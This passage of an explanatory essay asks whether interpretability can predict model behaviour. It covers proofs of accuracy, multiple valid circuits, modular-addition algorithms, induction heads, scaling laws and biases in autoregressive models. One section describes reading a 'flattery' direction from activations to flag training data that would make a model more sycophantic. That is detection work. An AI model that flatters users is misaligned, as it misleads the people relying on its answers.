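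The simplest proof runs the model on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention head to show that success on certain simple sequences guarantees success on more complicated ones. To certify the input 10, 50, 3, 7, for example, the proof only has to check sequences that end in 7, have 50 as their largest number and contain at most one other number, either 10 or 3. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of a number.

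The table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations for four of the 102 strategies and the accuracy each guarantees on average across 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

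The models' true accuracy is 99.92%, so the shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy than the models actually have. This is because a proof, unlike ordinary ablation, must in effect give the unexplained parts of a model whatever values would do the most damage. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

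Average accuracy can be estimated by sampling, which takes little compute. Running one of these models on 10,000 random inputs would estimate its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which is more informative than a guarantee of at least 70%. The advantage of a proof is that it gives certainty, where sampling gives high confidence. But a guarantee about average accuracy doesn't identify the inputs that fail, and Gross and colleagues acknowledged that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the models.

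The proof strategies carried over to other models. The researchers worked out the mechanism in one network, then applied the strategies to all 151 networks trained with different random seeds, and to 604 more that took input lists of different lengths.

### How far have the proofs scaled?

By late 2026, nobody had used this approach to prove anything useful about a whole language model of realistic size. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as having to write a proof by hand for each model and task. It describes a way to generate the proof from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe many layers.

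The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The method gives a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer, but for the whole model the guarantee is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. The difficulty is in how errors build up:

*error after a layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error from the layer*

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* is 2 in every layer, for example, the bound on an early error grows about a thousandfold over ten layers. The real errors may largely cancel out, but we can't assume that in the proof without explaining why they do. Gross and colleagues had encountered the same problem inside a single attention head.

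*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a mechanism found on one input persists when the activations change slightly, which is more modest than bounding accuracy over all inputs. Certification addresses a weakness of patching, which usually tests particular examples. But the method has handled several layers at once only in an artificial transformer, with a maximum of four layers, and it doesn't cover swapping one word for another. For now, these guarantees are much too limited to replace testing.

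### Were failed predictions reported?

A list of successful predictions is hard to interpret unless we know how many the researchers tested. Varma and colleagues confirmed all four of the predictions they reported. This would be strong evidence if they made only those four, and weaker evidence if they chose them from a longer list. There's no sign that they did, but readers can't tell from a published paper unless the researchers recorded their predictions before running the experiments.

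The other cases include some useful negative results. Gurnee and colleagues reported all 180 character pairs, including the many with little effect. They also said they made little progress when they first tried to understand line breaks with probes and patching alone, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Gross and colleagues included proof strategies that guaranteed almost nothing. But these are failures of methods. In none of them did someone derive a claim about behaviour from a circuit and find it false. The closest example is the looped transformer's 8.3%, which came from a different team two years after the original proposal.

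The choice of tasks is a more definite source of bias. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. That's sensible advice for finding circuits, but it means the successes come from favourable cases. Modular addition, invented facts and finding the largest of four numbers are also much simpler than most of what people want to predict about a language model.

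These cases are good evidence that a circuit can lead to a correct prediction that few people would have made from outputs alone, but poor evidence of how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would have to write down every prediction before testing it, report the failures, and ask someone who has seen only the model's outputs to predict the results of the same experiments.

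## Are circuits stable enough to support laws?

Gurnee and colleagues' prediction about "@@" concerned a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A law about circuits would have to cover networks that nobody has examined yet. For that, similar circuits would have to appear in different networks, and researchers would need a reliable way to recognise them. Many interpretability researchers hope that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, which is known as the universality hypothesis. But it isn't clear that even one network has a single correct circuit diagram.

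### One small network, thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it with both of the usual strategies for explaining a network.

The "where-then-what" strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then worked through each circuit layer by layer and listed every logic gate (such as "and" or "or") that fitted each neuron's activations. They found 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

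The "what-then-where" strategy, which distributed alignment search also follows, needs candidate algorithms. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, including these:

- "A or B" is true, and "A and B" is false.
- "A and not B" is true, or "B and not A" is true.

If both inputs are 1, the two intermediate values are both true in the first algorithm and both false in the second. The algorithms therefore take different steps, although their outputs always agree. Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network's neurons that passed every swap test, including at least one for each algorithm.

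As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further. In a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

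These counts may exaggerate the problem for language models. An XOR network has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, and these provide very little evidence for distinguishing between explanations. The circuit search also tests only for sufficiency. If two parts of a network can each compute XOR, both pass, whether or not the full network relies on them. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would, and nobody can list all the circuits of a language model to check.

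### Several mechanisms inside one task

A circuit can also pass its tests while mixing mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts. Standard circuit-finding methods average each connection's importance over all prompts in a dataset and keep the most important connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what this averaging does when a dataset is built to combine two tasks.

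One task was simple addition. The other was entity binding, with prompts such as "The cup is in box A, the coin is in box B. Box A contains the". For each circuit, they kept the top 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B and measured

*faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)*

where the score is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit.

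| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit shared 15% of its connections only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the entity-binding circuit. Someone who saw only the last row could easily miss this and conclude that a single mechanism handles both tasks.

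A circuit found on one version of a task may not hold on another. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by putting three people instead of two in the name task's sentences about who gave what to whom, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on another. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs from the name task transferred both ways, which suggests that the well-known 2022 diagram of that task's circuit may cover only some of the sentences it seems to describe.

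Transfer in only one direction is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because a harder variant might use everything the easier one uses and more. The circuits' connections also differed less than the test results might suggest. The median overlap (the connections in both circuits as a share of those in either) was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

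Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for them before looking for circuits. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this grouping put 87–100% of the examples into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups. The method helps in the clearest cases, but it can't yet establish how many mechanisms a task involves.

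### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is convenient for comparing networks because researchers can train many of them on the same sums. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the name Clock for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and showed that very similar networks use a different algorithm, Pizza.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The networks had 59 numbers, but the twelve hours of a clock face are enough to show the difference:

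- **Clock** adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the total. Four o'clock is at 120 degrees, so 4 + 4 gives 240 degrees, which is eight o'clock.
- **Pizza** finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

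For inputs *a* and *b*, the scores for a candidate answer *c* are:

*Clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )*

*Pizza: | cos( w(a − b)/2 ) | × cos( w(a + b − c) )*

On the clock face, *w* is 30 degrees. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the score depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

| Sum | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
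| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is its centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so Pizza can't distinguish the two pairs even though their sums differ. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle isn't opposite on the others.

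Clock needs to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased. Wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. These regularities let researchers predict the algorithm from the network's design.

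The difference also matters for predicting the effect of an intervention. When the researchers removed all but one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for inputs certain distances apart, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. Both networks were perfectly accurate when intact, so their ordinary answers would not have revealed the difference.

Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, and among deeper ones the figure was 12% or less. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

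### Is there one algorithm behind both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a more abstract procedure. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows when a number can be identified from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one that fits both.

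Each frequency in a network provides a clue of this kind, but an approximate one that favours a group of candidate answers. Together, several clues clearly favour one answer. Clock and Pizza differ only in how they compute the clues.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If there are *n* numbers and the network picks *m* frequencies at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than *δm*, with probability at least *ρ*, whenever

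*m > ( 2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ) ) / ( ln(π/δ) − 1 )*

The highest possible score is *m*. Four frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance of a lead of a tenth of that score for 59 numbers, and eight are enough for 5,900. The number needed grows with the logarithm of *n*, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grew in the same way over several orders of magnitude.

The result is one of the better candidates for a law about internal mechanisms because it is quantitative and holds for several network designs. But networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding are a known exception, using about *n*/2 frequencies. Adding a layer or a learned embedding sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

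In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock circuit, as described in 2023, doesn't arise in practice. They found that the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention formed the same disc in both the Clock and the Pizza networks published by the 2023 team. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable by this measure. A network that receives its two inputs side by side, instead of added together, forms a doughnut, and the disc is a projection of that doughnut into fewer dimensions.

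This is good evidence that the original contrast was too sharp. But the two published networks failed differently when reduced to one circle, and an account that treats them as the same can't predict that difference. The abstract algorithm covers more networks but supports fewer predictions about each. In terms of Kim's objection, a finding about one of these networks projects to the others only if it depends on what they share, such as the need for several frequencies.

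### How induction heads work

In Rai and colleagues' tests, sequence completion was the only task in which every pair of variants transferred both ways, in all three models. Researchers use this task to study induction heads, which are probably the strongest candidate for a law about circuits in language models.

An induction head continues a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which the head helps to continue with "sat":

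1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token onto the next one. The first "sat" now carries a record that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position whose record matches "cat", and so attends to the first "sat".
3. The head copies "sat" to the output, which raises its logit.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, even pairs the model has never seen together. To identify these heads, Olsson and colleagues feed a model a random sequence of tokens twice and look for heads that attend to the token that should come next and raise its score.

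They found such heads in language models of every size they examined, as long as the model had more than one layer. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the same for eight small open models. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a scale of how well it finds the right token, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

One candidate quantitative law describes when induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. They used a minimal task and a modified transformer, so the rule may not carry over to full-sized language models.

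### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict what follows, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. This measure improved suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They said their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

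People often use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should answer "slow", which appears nowhere in the prompt. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that if models could only copy from the examples, they would fail whenever the right label was missing.

Function-vector heads are another possible explanation. Their combined output is a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite", and adding it to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, patched in one head's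 average output from intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both roles, but heads that scored highly for one also tended to score fairly highly for the other. This could have misled earlier studies, since removing "induction heads" might also remove some heads that carry the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the top heads of each kind while sparing the top 2% of the other:

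- **Learning from examples:** Removing function-vector heads did substantial damage. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little as removing random heads.
- **Loss at later tokens:** In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect, though the difference shrank as models grew.

The 2022 claim therefore holds up better for the measure Olsson and colleagues used than for learning from examples. The relative importance of the two kinds of head also changes with scale. In the smallest model, they mattered about equally for learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that strong versions of the universality hypothesis are doubtful.

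A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. A description of a head that is correct early in training may therefore be wrong by the end.

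*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division of labour in three models, but the depth-grown model and the looped one, which reuses its layers, relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the strongest induction head clearly impaired copying in three models but had weak or non-significant effects in the GPT-2 family. So we can predict that a new model will have induction heads much more reliably than we can predict how much it will rely on them.

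### What recurs from one model to the next?

The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so there's no reason to expect head 9.9 to do the same job in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which components of different models can correspond:

- **Functional:** they do the same job.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
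- **Positional:** they are at a similar depth in the network.
- **Relational:** they connect to other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

Induction heads do well on the first four. Trott tested development and position with an even simpler component, the heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, which the induction mechanism depends on for its first step. The test covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each.

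In all four model sizes, heads that attend to the preceding token formed at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to that token. In larger models, this attention rose slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. The heads' location was much less consistent than their timing. Even among copies of the smallest model, they appeared sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

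This comes close to a law-like regularity, because it lets us predict what we will find with a new random seed or in a somewhat larger model. But the Pythia models all share a basic design and training data, so we can't tell from these results what would happen if either changed. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether they contribute to the output. The test was deliberately narrow, because if findings generalise across models at all, they should do so in the easiest case.

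One objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in any new model, which would make general laws unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences they found. For prediction, a stronger reply is that nobody can trace a circuit in a model that hasn't been trained yet.

### Grouping equivalent explanations

If many explanations fit a network, some of them may differ only in unimportant ways. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They developed a test for whether two models share an explanation, and nobody has to write the explanation down:

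1. Make a variant of the first model by changing components outside its circuit. This shouldn't affect how it does the task.
2. Check whether the first model's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the second model's.
3. Repeat this with many variants, and with the two models' roles reversed.

If the models use the same algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer in about half of the comparisons. The "congruity" score is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model's own variant is always closer. For example, congruity is 0.96 if the variant is closer in 104 of 200 comparisons and 0.10 if it is closer in 190.

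Sun and Toneva checked the test on transformers, each built to use one of six known algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Congruity was high between networks that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks that sort the list in different ways, and 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

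On the name task, average congruity was at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one shared circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. A regularity about this task might therefore hold within a family and fail outside it. It would still be useful, since someone could study a small Pythia model and apply the findings to one many times larger.

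The test only partly avoids the problem of multiple circuits. To make the variants, researchers need to know which components lie outside the circuit, and different valid circuits could exclude different components.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough. Similarly, physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but give identical predictions. When critics of distributed alignment search objected that a swap might work through a normally dormant pathway, its defenders also appealed to usefulness, replying that the method still allows prediction and control.

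For predicting what a network will do, it doesn't matter which valid explanation is true as long as they all give the same prediction. Cases where their predictions differ are worth testing by experiment. Success on familiar inputs isn't enough, because explanations that agree on those inputs can differ on others.

A law about circuits also needs a way to recognise the same circuit in a new network. If a search can return any of 85 circuits, two researchers could examine the same new network and disagree about whether it confirms the law. Induction heads largely avoid this problem because researchers identify them with a standard test, a random sequence repeated twice, which they can run on a new model without first agreeing on a complete circuit.

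## Do behaviour-level and concept-level accounts predict as well?

AI companies need to know how well a network will perform before they pay to train it. At that point it has no circuits to trace. They estimate its performance with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of data it learns from. Fitting a scaling law doesn't require examining a model's internals, because the formula has no terms for attention heads or features.

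### Predicting a model before training it

Most scaling laws predict loss, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each token that actually comes next. A loss of 2.53 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%, and a loss of 1.97 means about 14%. The most popular formula comes from the 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues that introduced the language model Chinchilla:

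*L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for a limited model and limited data. Researchers train many small models, fit the five constants to the results, and put the planned model's size into the formula.

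Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original runs from a published graph and fitted the constants again:

*L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658*

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the three terms are 1.817, 0.357 and 0.356, which gives a loss of 2.530. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that means 1.4 trillion tokens. The second and third terms fall to 0.082 and 0.075, and the predicted loss is 1.974. Compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so this extrapolation covers a 4,900-fold increase in compute.

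The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally obtained give a different answer for the larger model:

| Model | Loss with refitted constants | Loss with original constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.530 | 2.531 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.974 | 1.921 |

The original constants were off because the fitting program stopped too early. A gap of 0.05 matters because loss falls slowly at this scale. With the original constants, a model half as large trained on half as much data, and so with a quarter of the compute, would already reach a loss of 1.974.

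### How accurate are the forecasts?

The Marin project registered in advance a forecast of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, the largest in its Delphi series of open language models. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for a smaller model in the series, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. The forecast took 300 times less compute than training the large model. Because it was registered in advance, it can't be a lucky forecast picked after the result was known, a possibility readers can't exclude for most published circuit predictions.

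*Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. The Marin team's own forecast was off by an average of 0.018, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149. Scaling laws also work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports forecasts for five particle-physics models that used up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit, with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%.

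But the same small runs can support very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for constants that fit them at least as well as the standard procedure's. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure often misses the best fit, but better optimisation doesn't always remove it. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75. A single accurate forecast is therefore weaker evidence for a law than it looks, because an equally good fit to the same runs could have given a different forecast.

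In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that laws from small models often fail partly because small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, they couldn't reliably estimate a law. With 256, they got an accurate one from models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and it held for models about ten times larger. For still larger models, the forecast depends increasingly on *E*, and their estimates of *E* varied widely from one sample of runs to the next. They also compared two transformer designs, one of which did better at every size tested. That design would eventually fall behind if each design had its own *E*, but would stay ahead if both shared one.

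### From loss to abilities

People usually care about what a model can do, and loss is only a stand-in for that. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted benchmark accuracy directly from compute, *C*:

*−log(accuracy) = A/C^α*

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted accuracy for guessing. For example, if α were 0.2 for a benchmark, ten times as much compute would raise accuracy from 50% to 65%. They fitted the law to smaller models and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 percentage points over 12 benchmarks and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems.

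In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). The earlier paper had used experiments with 20 times less compute to predict the average error across tasks. Individually, only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the same contrast between smooth averages and erratic single tasks. An average is useful for deciding whether to train a model, but it's a poor guide to whether the model will be able to do a particular task.

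The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues studied popular benchmarks, used the same ratio of tokens to parameters throughout the 6.7-fold test, and fitted only results at least five points above chance. That cutoff is statistically sensible, but it means the law can't be fitted to tasks on which every small model still scores near chance. Those are the tasks where a larger model is most likely to surprise people.

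Changes in conditions also break these laws. Two teams tested models on the same common-sense questions after training them on the same text, but they used different architectures and different numbers of answer choices. Performance rose and fell with scale in one team's experiments and followed a clean trend in the other's. Lourie and colleagues (2026) add that two models with equal loss have equal abilities only if their training data is the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best accuracy available for a given amount of compute stayed mostly stable across generations of models, except in mathematics, where it kept rising. A mathematics law fitted to the older models would have underestimated the newer ones.

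So a scaling law meets the two criteria for a law-like regularity, but only within one training recipe. There, it carries over to models that nobody has trained, and it supports claims about what would happen with more parameters or more data, though not with a different kind of data or a different recipe.

### Predicting mistakes from the training task

A scaling law for loss doesn't identify the questions a model will get wrong. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted some of those mistakes by thinking about what language models learn to do. Most of their training consists of predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that models would therefore lean towards probable text even in tasks with a single right answer, where probability should be irrelevant. (This is close to an analysis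 at Marr's computational level, applied to the training task instead of the user's task.)

Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

*P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)*

One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. One coded message stood for "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every other sentence, so the second doesn't matter. But if a model decodes imperfectly, the letters might favour "chanted" over "changed" by only 20 to 1, while ordinary English favours "changed" by 100 to 1 (both odds are made up). Together they favour "changed" by 5 to 1, and the model gets the answer wrong. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, answered "changed".

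The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on three tasks. The cipher figures are from the earlier preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023).

| Task | Right answer is probable text | Right answer is improbable text |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. In shift ciphers, for example, shifts of 1, 3 and 13 letters are the most common online. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of these shifts, and less than 3% for every other shift. Their third prediction, that the probability of the input would usually matter less than that of the output, held on most tasks. The clear exception was recalling the birthdays of public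 figures. A model can't work out a birthday from a name and must have seen it in training, so the theory implies that rare names should be harder.

These predictions were specific and could have failed. They also required less information than Prince and Pinker's predictions about the past-tense network, which depended on knowing how that network encoded words. The main weakness of these predictions is that they give only the direction of an effect. Claude 3 decoded some of the rare ciphers well and GPT-4 didn't, and nothing about next-word prediction explains the difference.

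### Did reasoning models change the pattern?

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was also trained to work through problems step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tests. It did better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

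The difference between rare and common tasks mostly disappeared, but it came back on harder versions of the tasks. For example, o1-preview sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, except when every word in the list began with "i". On acronyms, it scored 100% with the words' first letters and 99.9% with their second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, a difference that a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

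o1-preview is two years old and much stronger models have replaced it, so these figures aren't a guide to what current models can do. The theory doesn't predict that models will fail, only that some examples will be harder than others, and better models could keep that pattern while getting nearly everything right. It also leaves a question about mechanism open. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's preference for probable text could arise while it writes each word or while it chooses between lines of reasoning. Knowing the training task isn't enough to decide between them.

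### Reading a trait from activations

Concept-level methods do look inside a model. One family of them, representation engineering, studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. A common way to find the direction for a trait, such as flattery, is as follows:

1. Write two sets of instructions, one asking for flattering replies and one for frank replies, and give the model the same questions under both.
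2. Record the activations in one layer as the model replies, and average them separately for the two sets.
3. Subtract the frank average from the flattering average. The result is the direction for flattery.
4. To score a new reply, measure how far its activations lie along that direction.

In a layer with only two neurons, if the flattering replies average (5, 4) and the frank ones average (1, 1), the direction is the difference, (4, 3), which has length 5. A reply with activations (4, 2) then scores (4×4 + 3×2)/5 = 4.4.

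*Persona Vectors* (2025) used such directions to forecast how training data would change a model's character. One way is to compare a dataset's replies with the replies the model itself would give to the same prompts. In the two-neuron example, suppose the dataset's replies average (4, 2) and the model's own average (2, 1). Their scores are 4.4 and 2.2, so training on the dataset should make the model more flattering. A developer could flag the dataset before training on it.

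This is a forecast about further training, one of the harder things to predict from a network's present behaviour. A simpler, behaviour-level alternative is to have a person or another language model read the training replies and rate them for flattery. That should work when the flattery is obvious, so reading the activations would help most when it is subtle.

The method doesn't identify a circuit. It locates flattery in a layer's activations but doesn't show which heads or MLPs put it there, which later components use it, or how training strengthens it. If adding the direction to a model's activations made its replies more flattering, that would show that later components respond to the direction, but not which ones. The forecast can be accurate without this information as long as the link between the direction and the trait survives training, but predicting when the link will break might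 require a circuit.

### Should research start from the top?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already made a general case for this kind of work in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that language models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the interesting properties belong to the system as a whole. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. They think AI researchers should likewise look for rules at the level where behaviour is most regular, and recommend representation engineering for this.

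Their most interesting argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind probably leaves out some of what a leading model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough to capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that does the same. The omissions are likely to be rare cases, which is where safety problems often arise.

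This is a good argument against expecting a complete and readable account of a large model, but it applies equally to every short account, including the ones its proponents prefer. A scaling law, for example, has five constants and leaves out all the rare cases. A circuit-level account can also be useful without covering the whole model. Gurnee and colleagues described only how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines, and that led them to a rare case, the stray "@@" that disrupts the model's count.

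Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep much of their behaviour after losing entire layers, and suggest that single components matter less than how they are organised. That may be right, but researchers learned about one source of this resilience, the backup heads in GPT-2 small, by studying single components. The comparison with the weather also gives some support to mechanistic accounts. Forecasters ignore molecules, but many of their models calculate how masses of air push on each other, which makes them coarse mechanistic accounts rather than records of past weather.

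Their argument from the track record is harder to answer. Besides the poor results for sparse autoencoders, they cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months analysing one task in Chinchilla. The components the researchers found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Rai and colleagues later measured the same problem in smaller models. A circuit that works for only one format can't support predictions about other formats.

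### Is there any shortcut to running the model?

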